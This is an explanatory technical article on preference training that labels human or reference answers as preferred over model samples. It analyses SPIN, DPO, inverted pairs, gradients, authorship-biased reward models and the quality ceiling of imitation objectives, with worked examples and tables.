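# When a language model's answers are better than the human demonstrations it is trained to prefer

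## How human text comes to be labelled as the preferred response

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of one answer, the *chosen response*, relative to the other, the *rejected response*. Usually a judge (a person or another model) reads both answers and picks one. Some developers skip this comparison. They label a human-written answer as chosen, have the model in training answer the same prompt, and label the model's answer as rejected. This shortcut works as long as the human answer is better, but language models have improved a good deal since researchers first adopted it.

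*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair in which the dataset's answer is worse than the model's. The prompt quotes a blog post about a professional football kicker who shows his children no mercy at kickball, and asks for a paraphrase of one sarcastic sentence about fathers who show off. The dataset's answer asks whether someone can rephrase the sentence, then repeats the sentence unchanged. The model's answer is a little clumsy but adequate. It explains that fathers feel the need to demonstrate their football skills even if their children never get to win, and adds that the speaker seems to find this annoying. Under self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method the paper studies, the dataset's answer is the chosen response and the model's is the rejected one. A pair like this, with the worse answer marked as chosen, is an *inverted pair*.

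A machine wrote the answers that papers on SPIN call "human-annotated". The answers come from the UltraChat dataset, and *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SPIN, reports that UltraChat's dialogues were generated with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. The labelling works the same way as it would with human text, but experiments on UltraChat can't show how good human writing is.

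### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

A *demonstration*, $y_h$, is an answer that a person writes to a prompt $x$ as an example to imitate. A *model sample*, $y_m$, is an answer that the model being trained generates for the same prompt. The model is a *policy*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which uses parameters $\theta$ to assign a probability to each answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

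*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses demonstrations alone. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_h)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and demonstrations in the dataset. The loss falls as the model gives the demonstrations more probability. It contains no comparison, so a careless demonstration pulls on the model in the same way as an excellent one.

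Comparisons enter with preference data. In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt and human labellers say which they prefer. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

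$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is a score for how good the answer is, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A *reward model* is a separate network that learns $r$ by making the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model.

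*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) gets rid of the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the penalized objective: for any reward $r$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the score of an answer, the loss is

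$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The score $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the answer's *implicit reward*. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less probable. The loss falls as the implicit reward of $y_w$ rises above that of $y_l$. The procedure can learn about quality only from which answer is labelled $y_w$, so if the labels were swapped, the same formula would train the model in the opposite direction.

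### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN needs no labellers. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a model $\pi_{\theta_0}$ that SFT has already fitted to a dataset of prompts and demonstrations.
2. For each prompt $x$ in that same dataset, sample an answer $y_m$ from the current model $\pi_{\theta_t}$.
3. Pair it with the demonstration for the prompt. The demonstration $y_h$ is the chosen response and $y_m$ the rejected one.
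4. Keep a frozen copy of $\pi_{\theta_t}$ and train a new model $\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}$ to minimize the loss below.
5. Make the new model the current one and return to step 2.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a *round* (Chen and colleagues say "iteration" and count from 0). The loss is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta, \theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_m \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}),$$

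with $\lambda$ in the role that $\beta$ plays in DPO. And since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is the same function as $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss, term for term, with $y_w = y_h$, $y_l = y_m$ and last round's model as the reference. The description of SPIN in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for this kind of training, is to the same effect: build pairs of human "chosen" and generated "rejected" answers, then update the weights with the DPO loss.

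Chen and colleagues object to equating SPIN with DPO and call the two methods "fundamentally different". They point out that SPIN runs in rounds by design, that it also works with other loss functions (such as a hinge loss), and that it needs only an SFT dataset, whereas DPO needs a preference dataset. The first two points are fair but have no bearing on how answers are labelled. The third is relevant because SPIN does without a preference dataset by always labelling the human-written answer as preferred.

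The derivation in the SPIN paper, however, supports a different reading of the label. It treats training as a game in which a "main player" learns a function that scores how likely an answer is to have come from the dataset rather than the model, while an "opponent" tries to produce answers that the function cannot distinguish from the dataset's. On this reading the label is always correct, because it means only that the demonstration came from the dataset, however bad the demonstration is. According to the paper's convergence theorem, the game ends when the model reproduces the dataset's distribution. The label becomes a claim about quality only when somebody uses the method to make a model better, which is the purpose stated in the paper's title.

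Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, keep the two aims apart. They distinguish the answers people prefer from an assistant from the answers people themselves would write, and they train on human-over-model pairs expressly to make a model sound more like people. For that purpose a dull human answer beats a brilliant model answer, and the pair isn't inverted at all. (It didn't work very well even so. Plain SFT on the human answers brought the model much closer to human writing than the preference pairs did.)

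Using SPIN to improve a model assumes that $y_h$ is better than $y_m$ for most prompts. Chen and colleagues base this assumption on a "persistent quality gap" they still noticed after SFT between the dataset's answers and those of their 7-billion-parameter model. They illustrate the gap with a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The chosen answer disclaims access to current data and says that buses have historically been the most popular. The rejected answer puts cars first with 55% and gives exact shares for public transport, bicycles and walking, which Chen and colleagues suspect the model made up.

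They are probably right about the percentages, but the chosen answer is probably wrong about the buses. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Travel to work, England and Wales*, which reports the 2021 census, 44.5% of working people in England drove a car or van to work. Pandemic restrictions distorted that census, and Southampton may not follow the national pattern, but cars are a far better guess than buses. So the chosen answer in the showcase pair is better on caution but likely worse on the fact the user asked for. After one round of training, the model had dropped its percentages, moved public transport to the top of its list, and put private cars last, together with taxis.

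The assumption was still reasonable for its time. Every prompt in an SFT dataset already had a demonstration, so making the pairs required only the computing time to sample from the model. The DPO-trained version of the same model in Chen and colleagues' comparison had needed about 62,000 extra pairs judged by GPT-4. With a weak model, a careful judge would agree with most authorship labels, and a training method can still work when some labels are wrong.

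### The same shortcut in Atari games

The idea predates chat models. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. A reward model learned from pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, in which an annotator had marked the better play. In most runs the annotator was a program that consulted the true score. In one version of the experiment, Ibarz and colleagues also paired every clip in the initial batch with a random clip from a human expert's demonstrations and labelled the human clip as preferred, without asking an annotator. This added 1,000 pairs to the 500 initial comparisons.

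Games have scores, so the demonstrator's skill is easier to check than it usually is with text. The agent's scores below come from the runs with automatic labels and the most annotation.

| Game | Demonstrator's average score | Agent's score | Effect of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | helped |
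| Breakout | 38 | 85 | hurt |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | no significant difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | no significant difference |

The labels helped in three games that are hard to explore, where the human stayed well ahead of the agent, but hurt in Breakout, where the agent overtook the human. Ibarz and colleagues blame the quality of the demonstrations. The human player never used the game's best-known trick, which is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. People worry about the same failure with text, as in the kickball example that Yang and colleagues gave seven years later.

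Breakout is only one game, however, and its scores are noisy because they depend heavily on whether an agent happens to discover tunnelling. The agent also beat the human in Pong and Enduro, where the automatic labels did no clear damage. (The demonstrations themselves did harm in Enduro, but Ibarz and colleagues also used them for direct imitation.) The effect may have been mild partly because Ibarz and colleagues made the automatic labels once, when the agent had barely begun to learn, so most of the labels were presumably true when made. SPIN makes new labels in every round, against a model that is supposed to be getting better.

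### Reference answers as winners in 2026

Developers still label preference data by who or what wrote each response, including in domains where no person wrote the preferred one. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) present about 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, which means writing correctly formatted requests to software such as a price lookup. The chosen response is the reference call from Toucan, an existing dataset of successful conversations whose three parts are named after the models that generated them (Kimi-K2, OSS and Qwen). To get rejected responses, they had six small models attempt the same call and kept the attempts that differed from the reference. In one pair, both calls name the right function and ask for the price of Bitcoin, but the reference gives the currency as "usd" and the small model gives it as "USD".

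Pötzsch and colleagues say that the rejected call, which uses "USD", would fail against a case-sensitive interface. That is true, but an interface that ignores case would return the same price for both calls. Their pipeline doesn't run the calls to find out. It scores each call by its agreement with the reference, which gives 0.79 for "USD" and always 1.0 for the chosen call, because the chosen call is the reference. They warn that the dataset may contain rejected calls that are valid alternatives and chosen calls that are errors. One of their own examples has such an error. A reference call for a weather forecast returned the message that the city "Lisbon" was not found, because the tool required "Lisboa", yet the dataset includes it as the chosen response with a perfect score. The rejected call in that pair was worse, since it left out half of what the user had asked for. Rejected calls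 will often be worse, because Pötzsch and colleagues picked small models precisely for their tendency to make errors. A rejected call is more likely to be better than the chosen one if someone runs the same pipeline with a strong model generating the rejected calls.

In the dataset from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert-written answer is preferred in 91% of the 5,386 pairs. A model's answer is preferred in the other 9%, so authorship did not decide every label in this dataset. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with safety refusals in which human-written refusals were the chosen responses and the model's own answers were the rejected ones. The model began to refuse too much and lost other abilities. When trained on refusals it had written itself under a suitable instruction, it learned the same behaviour without these problems. The report's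 explanation is that the human refusals were very improbable text for the model, which is easy to mistake for poor quality when a human-preferred dataset gives disappointing results. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a successor to SPIN, aims to make SPIN's training more stable.

### The argument against the shortcut

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers of a SPIN-trained 7-billion-parameter model with those in UltraChat, and in each round it rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal or better. That figure includes ties, so the *inversion rate* $p$, the share of pairs in which the model's answer is strictly better, was lower. $p$ also depends on the judge's taste. Another of their example prompts asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. In the dataset's answer, the assistant says in one line that it can't buy or review clothes, while the model warmly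 describes a blouse it never owned. Yang and colleagues count the model's answer as better, as will a judge who reads the prompt as a writing exercise, but a judge who cares most about honesty may disagree.

With these pieces in place, the case against labelling by authorship has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Direction.** Training with $y_h$ as the chosen response pulls the model towards $y_h$ and away from $y_m$, whatever the two answers contain.
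2. **Quality.** Once a model is good enough, $y_m$ is often better than $y_h$.
3. **Judgement.** Some judge can tell reliably which of the two is better. Otherwise nobody could establish the second premise, or put the labels right.
4. **Conclusion.** So training penalizes the model for its improvements, and does so more often as the model gets better.

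## What training does with a pair labelled the wrong way round

The first premise, about the direction of training, follows directly from the DPO loss for a single pair, but it needs a correction for a dataset in which only some pairs are inverted.

### What counts as an inverted pair

Let $q(x,y)$ be the quality a judge assigns to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A pair with $y_h$ chosen and $y_m$ rejected is inverted if $q(x,y_m) > q(x,y_h)$. This definition compares only the two answers in the pair, so it leaves out some other pairs that teach a model little or harm it. The table uses made-up scores out of 10, and its last column gives the average score of the model's answers to the same prompt.

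| Pair | Demonstration | Model sample | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Two equally good answers | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two poor answers in the right order | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Right order, but the demonstration is below the model's usual standard | 5 | 4 | 7 |

When two answers are equally good, neither label is right. A person would pick each about half the time, but labelling by authorship always picks the demonstration. The pair carries no information about quality, yet it still trains the model to write like the demonstrator. When both answers are poor but the preferred one is better, the label is correct, and the pair is useful to a model that usually scores 2.

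In the last row, the model wrote an unusually bad answer. The label is correct, but training on the pair raises the probability of an answer that scores 5 in a model whose answers usually score 7. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, give evidence that weak chosen answers do harm even when every label is right. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on pairs ranked by an automatic judge. In one version of the data, half the pairs had weaker chosen answers. DPO produced a worse model from this mixed data than from the uniformly strong data, while reinforcement learning with a separate reward model did about equally well on both. An inverted pair misleads both methods because both learn from the order of the answers. A reward model needs only that order, but DPO also raises the probability of the chosen text itself, which is probably why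 the weaker chosen answers made its results worse.

One demonstration can cause both problems. If 70% of the model's answers to a prompt are better than the demonstration, 70% of the sampled pairs will be inverted. The rest will be ordered correctly, but their chosen answer, the demonstration, is still worse than most of the model's answers. The inversion rate doesn't include these pairs, but the filter Morimura and colleagues propose can catch them by comparing each chosen answer with a new answer from the model.

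Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, describe the problem as a gap in the theory of self-play. For a "nontrivial subset of prompts", they write, the dataset's answer can be comparable to the model's or partly worse, which makes the preference signal "ambiguous or misspecified". "Ambiguous" fits pairs of equally good answers, and "misspecified" fits pairs where the dataset's answer is worse. They warn that the implicit reward can overfit to such comparisons and destabilize training. They propose bounding the implicit reward, which limits how much a mislabelled pair can change the model, but training on that pair still favours the worse answer.

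### The gradient term by term

Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues derived that direction:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raises the chosen}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lowers the rejected}}\big)\Big].$$

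The constant $\beta$ scales the whole expression. The two terms in the inner bracket set the direction. The formula includes no measure of the answers' quality, so the labels alone determine which answer goes in which term. The weight, a number between 0 and 1, depends on the gap between the two implicit rewards, which reflects how far training has already moved the two answers' probabilities. The weight is 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the other's, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.88 when the chosen response's is 2 lower.

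At the start of a SPIN round, the model in training is still identical to the reference policy, so every answer has an implicit reward of 0 and every pair has a weight of ½. The kickball pair, whose chosen response just repeats the user's sentence, counts as much as a pair with a superb demonstration. The size of the quality gap between the two responses doesn't affect the weight either. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) criticizes DPO for treating all preferences in a dataset as equal, although some are much stronger than others.

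Later in the round, the weights begin to differ between pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can make wrong labels more harmful. If the model has learned from the correct pairs to favour good answers, its implicit reward will disagree with the label on an inverted pair. The weight on that pair then rises above ½, and the pair affects the update more than the correct ones do. *FocalPO* (2025) describes DPO's weight as higher when the reward estimate is wrong, but "wrong" here can only mean that the estimate contradicts the label, and on an inverted pair the estimate may be right.

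*ROPO* assumes that wrong labels are scattered at random, so the model can learn what a good answer is from the majority and the errors then stand out. Labels based on authorship may not be wrong at random. If the demonstrations share some recognizable feature, such as being short, the model can satisfy every label in the dataset by writing shorter answers. It then comes to favor the chosen response in every pair, inverted or not, and all the weights shrink together, so they don't identify the inverted pairs.

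### Raising poor answers and lowering good ones

Training on an inverted pair makes a poor answer more probable and a good answer less probable. Morimura and colleagues argue that raising the poor answer's probability does more harm. A model can write many good answers to most prompts, so if it loses some of them, others remain. But because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, making a poor answer more probable takes probability away from other answers, including good ones.

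When training on one wrongly labelled pair lowers the probability of a good answer, the model's other answers gain that probability, because the total must stay at one. If the model is fairly good, most of the lost probability goes to other good answers, and the damage is slight.

Morimura and colleagues also offer a calculation. A small training step changes an answer's probability by roughly its current probability times the change in its log-probability. If the gradients for the two answers are about equally large and nearly orthogonal, the step changes both log-probabilities by similar amounts in opposite directions. The probability of the chosen response then moves $\delta$ times as much as that of the rejected one, where

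$$\delta = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

During DPO training, $\delta$ reportedly tends to rise above 1, which would make the chosen response more sensitive than the rejected one. With authorship labels, though, $\delta$ probably starts far below 1, because the model has just written the rejected answer and somebody else wrote the chosen one. Suppose the model gives the tokens of its own 100-token answer a typical probability of 0.6 each, and those of an equally long human answer 0.5. The human answer is then about 80 million times less probable. By the same calculation, the rejected answer's probability moves 80 million times as much as the chosen one's, so the rejected answer is the more sensitive one here.

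Morimura and colleagues call their assumptions strong. The assumptions largely held when they checked them on 120 pairs of answers, but GPT-2 large had written both answers in every pair. A model gives human text a lower probability than its own text, and low-probability tokens generally produce larger gradients, so it is doubtful that the two gradients are equal in size when a human wrote one answer and the model wrote the other. How training changes the probability of similar answers also matters far more to a user than the probability of one exact 100-token text.

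The claim that other good answers remain is also harder to defend for SPIN. Any good answer that gains probability in one round is more likely to be sampled in the next, and SPIN then rejects it too.

Rejecting everything is less destructive than it sounds, however, because SPIN rejects the bad samples as well. The model produces each answer as often as its probability dictates, and so, while the samples are fresh,

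$$\mathbb{E}_{y_m \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

If all pairs have the same weight, the pushes away from the model's samples cancel out on average. This leaves only the pull towards the demonstrations, which is the SFT gradient.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. When the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current model, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately SFT on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They tested this prediction on an 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the chosen response was the one a reward model scored highest out of five. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, this kind of DPO scored 19.0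 and plain SFT 18.7 with one set of prompts, and 37.6 and 35.8 with another. The two methods scored within a point of each other on each of four other benchmarks.

So the conclusion of Morimura and colleagues still holds, but for a different reason. Early in a round, the model loses good answers because the demonstrations contain fewer of them, while the effects of the rejections cancel out on average. The first premise of the case against the shortcut is therefore true of each pair but overstates the effect across many pairs. The cancellation weakens as the round goes on, because SPIN draws its samples once per round and keeps training on them while the model changes. The samples soon contain too much of whatever the old model tended to give, and rejecting them then has a real effect.

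Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. When the rejected response was always the worst answer, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best answer, replacing the worst rejected answer with a nearly-best one lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. This supports the view that rejecting good text does fairly little harm. But every pair in these experiments was labelled the right way round, so a good answer was rejected only in favour of a better one.

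### How the pushes add up

A simplified example shows how inverted and correct pairs combine. Suppose that every pair has the same quality gap, one point in favour of one answer or the other, and that the round has just begun, so that all the weights are equal. A correct pair pushes the model one unit towards quality and an inverted pair pushes it one unit away. At an inversion rate of $p$, the average push is

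$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2p.$$

A feature such as a certain length, a casual tone or the odd typo might appear in every demonstration and in no model sample. It is then always on the chosen side, so training pushes the model toward it at full strength in every pair.

| Inversion rate $p$ | Push towards quality | Push towards the human feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
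| 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 1.0 |

At 30% training still improves the model, but it changes the style two and a half times as strongly as the quality. At 50% it changes only the style. (A feature found in half the demonstrations and none of the samples would get half the push.)

Real quality gaps vary in size, so the average gap matters more than the number of inverted pairs. If 60% of pairs are inverted by one point each and the other 40% are correct by three points, training still favours the better answers by an average of 0.6 points. If only 30% are inverted, each by three points, and the rest are correct by one, the average is −0.2. A dataset in which a minority of demonstrations are much worse than the model's answers can therefore do more harm than one in which most are slightly worse.

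Random labelling errors weaken the signal by a similar factor. Liang and colleagues prove that if each label has a probability $\eta$ of being flipped, the best model under DPO predicts preferences with

$$P_\eta - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\eta)\big(P^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

after a little rearranging, where $P^*$ is the true probability that people prefer the first answer. Take a pair in which 90% of people prefer the first answer. With 30% of labels flipped, the model learns a preference of only 66%. The gap in implicit reward shrinks too. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), the ideal gap is $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, where $q$ is now the probability that the recorded label favours the first answer. That gives a drop from 2.2 to about 0.7.

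Random errors do much less harm than authorship labels. As long as the error rate $\eta$ is below 50%, training still favours the better answer, and the errors average out with more data. Authorship labels all fit one simple rule, "prefer the human text", so more data of the same kind only makes that rule easier to learn.

### Reward models that learn authorship

The same thing can happen to a separate reward model if its training pairs all set a demonstration against a model sample. Write $\pi_h$ for the distribution of the demonstrations and $\pi_m$ for that of the samples. As Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, note, a sufficiently flexible reward model trained on such pairs ends up ranking answers by

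$$\log \frac{\pi_h(y \mid x)}{\pi_m(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two answers, one written by a human and one by the model, and let $\pi_h$ and $\pi_m$ be the probabilities that each source gives an answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that $a$ is the human one as $\pi_h(a)\,\pi_m(b)$ to $\pi_h(b)\,\pi_m(a)$. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces those odds exactly when the score of an answer $y$ is $\log(\pi_h(y)/\pi_m(y))$, up to an additive constant. The score therefore measures how strongly an answer's text suggests a human author.

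Quality still affects the score, but only as evidence of who wrote the answer. While people write better answers than the model, a good answer is more likely to be human and scores higher. Once the model is better, a good answer is more likely to be the model's and scores lower. Suppose 60% of the model's answers are correct and only 30% of the demonstrations are. Correctness alone then lowers an answer's score by $\log 3.5$, or about 1.25, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one 78% of the time.

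A real reward model won't learn the exact ratio, and it may rely on whichever cue is easiest to learn. *DynaCF* (2026) reviews research which found that reward models pick up on length, formatting and stock phrases even when the labels come from genuine comparisons. When the labels instead record authorship, such cues can predict the label better than quality does.

Wiliński and colleagues observed this with answer length. Their demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than people, but the principle is the same. They trained a classifier to tell demonstrations from a model's samples using eight measured features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, and used its output as the reward. In one experiment, they left the classifier unchanged while a 3-billion-parameter model trained against it. The model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations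 averaged 532. By then, the classifier rated a random model answer as more like a demonstration than a real demonstration about 92% of the time. When they kept retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers, the length stayed near 648 tokens, and the final model beat the original in 86% of decided comparisons, compared with 58% when the classifier was left unchanged.

They also found that recognizing the source of an answer is a different skill from choosing between answers from the same source. Their classifiers ranked a demonstration above another model's sample 83% of the time for answers meant for adults and 91% of the time for answers meant for children. But when the same classifiers chose the best of 16 samples from that model, their choice beat a random sample in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 samples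 were too alike for any choice to help much, which may well be part of the reason.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) had predicted this kind of problem in *Inverse-RLignment*. They argue that a reward model trained on demonstrations and samples may learn "specific verb usage or response formats", and that the risk grows after SFT, when the two sources are closer in quality and have fewer other differences. They therefore leave the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They use the SFT model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's answers as the rejected ones, so that both come from versions of the same model. In their tests, with demonstrations by GPT-4, this reward model selected better answers than reward models trained directly on the demonstrations.

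The method removes most of the clues to authorship, but it works only if SFT made the model better. That was a safe assumption when GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. If the demonstrations are worse than the original model's own answers, SFT is likely to make those answers worse, and many of the new pairs will also be labelled the wrong way round.

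## Why matching demonstrations limits quality, and when models exceed it

SFT has no rejected answers, so its data contains no inverted pairs. It can still make a good model worse, because it trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations even where the model already writes better answers. SPIN has the same problem. Both methods have a *matching objective*: their loss is lowest for a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. The argument that such an objective limits quality runs as follows:

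1. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations.
2. Training brings the model to that point.
3. A model is as good as its samples are on average.
4. The demonstrations stay the same during training.
5. So the trained model is exactly as good as the average demonstration.

This helps a weak model, but it also means that training will make a model worse if it already writes better answers than the demonstrators. The first premise can be proved, but each of the other three can be false.

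### Where SFT and SPIN lead

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With $\pi_h$ as the distribution of the demonstrations, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

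The entropy $H$ measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary. Training cannot change it and can only shrink the KL divergence, which reaches zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi_h$.

SPIN has the same destination, by the convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues. It covers any loss $\ell$ that is convex and decreasing, with a downward slope at zero. If the model already reproduces the demonstrations, no change to it can lower the loss. If it doesn't, the loss can still fall for a suitable choice of $\lambda$. The first half has a short proof. When $y_h$ and $y_m$ come from the same distribution, any scoring function $f$ gives them equal scores on average, and because $\ell$ is convex,

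$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(y_h) - f(y_m))\big] \;\ge\; \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[f(y_h) - f(y_m)]\big) = \ell(0).$$

A model that stays as it is has a loss of exactly $\ell(0)$, so it can't do better.

A second theorem describes the result of a single round, provided that training finds the exact minimum of the logistic loss. The best score for telling demonstrations from samples is again the log ratio of the two sources, $\log(\pi_h/\pi_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model. SPIN's implicit reward is $\lambda \log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$. Setting the two equal, up to a constant, gives

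$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_h(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Quality doesn't appear in this formula. If the model gives an answer much more often than the demonstrators do, training makes that answer rarer, even if it is the best one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with quality scores of 5, 8 and 2. The demonstrators give them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the average demonstration scores 5.0. The model gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and averages 6.5. Yet the SFT loss is much higher for this model (1.77) than for a perfect imitator of the demonstrators (0.95). With $\lambda = 2$, a round of SPIN makes each answer's new probability proportional to the square root of the product of its old probability and the demonstrators' probability.

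| | Quality 5 | Quality 8 | Quality 2 | Average quality | Inversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the start | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 6.50 | 58% |
| After round 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 5.64 | 43% |
| After round 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 5.26 | 34% |
| After round 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 5.11 | 31% |
| Demonstrators | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 28% |

The inversion rate falls as quality falls, because a worse model beats the demonstrations less often. Someone who monitored only the inversion rate during self-play might mistake this drop for progress. The rate doesn't reach zero, because once the model reproduces the demonstrations, the two answers in a pair are interchangeable and the model's answer wins half of the pairs that aren't ties.

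The same formula helps a weaker model. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, its average would have risen from 3.5 to 4.3 in one round.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limit. They write that a fixed target distribution generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM". (With UltraChat as the target, the ceiling was the quality of a machine's answers.)

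### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by placing SPIN in an older family of methods. In *adversarial imitation learning*, which researchers have used to train robots, an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour without being told what the expert was trying to achieve. As in SPIN's game, one player looks for a reward $r$ that scores the expert's behaviour above the agent's, and the other adjusts the agent to earn more of it. For language models, Li and colleagues write the game as

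$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[g\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_h}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\Big) - \psi(r)\Big],$$

where $g$ is an increasing function and $\psi$ is a penalty that restrains the reward. SPIN needs only one network for both players, because its implicit reward serves as $r$. The choice of $g$ and $\psi$ determines which distance between model and demonstrations the game minimizes:

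| Variant | $g(t)$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN with the logistic loss | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | KL divergence |
| SPIN with a linear loss | $t$ | total variation |
| The new loss of Li and colleagues | $t$, with a penalty on squared rewards | a form of $\chi^2$ divergence |

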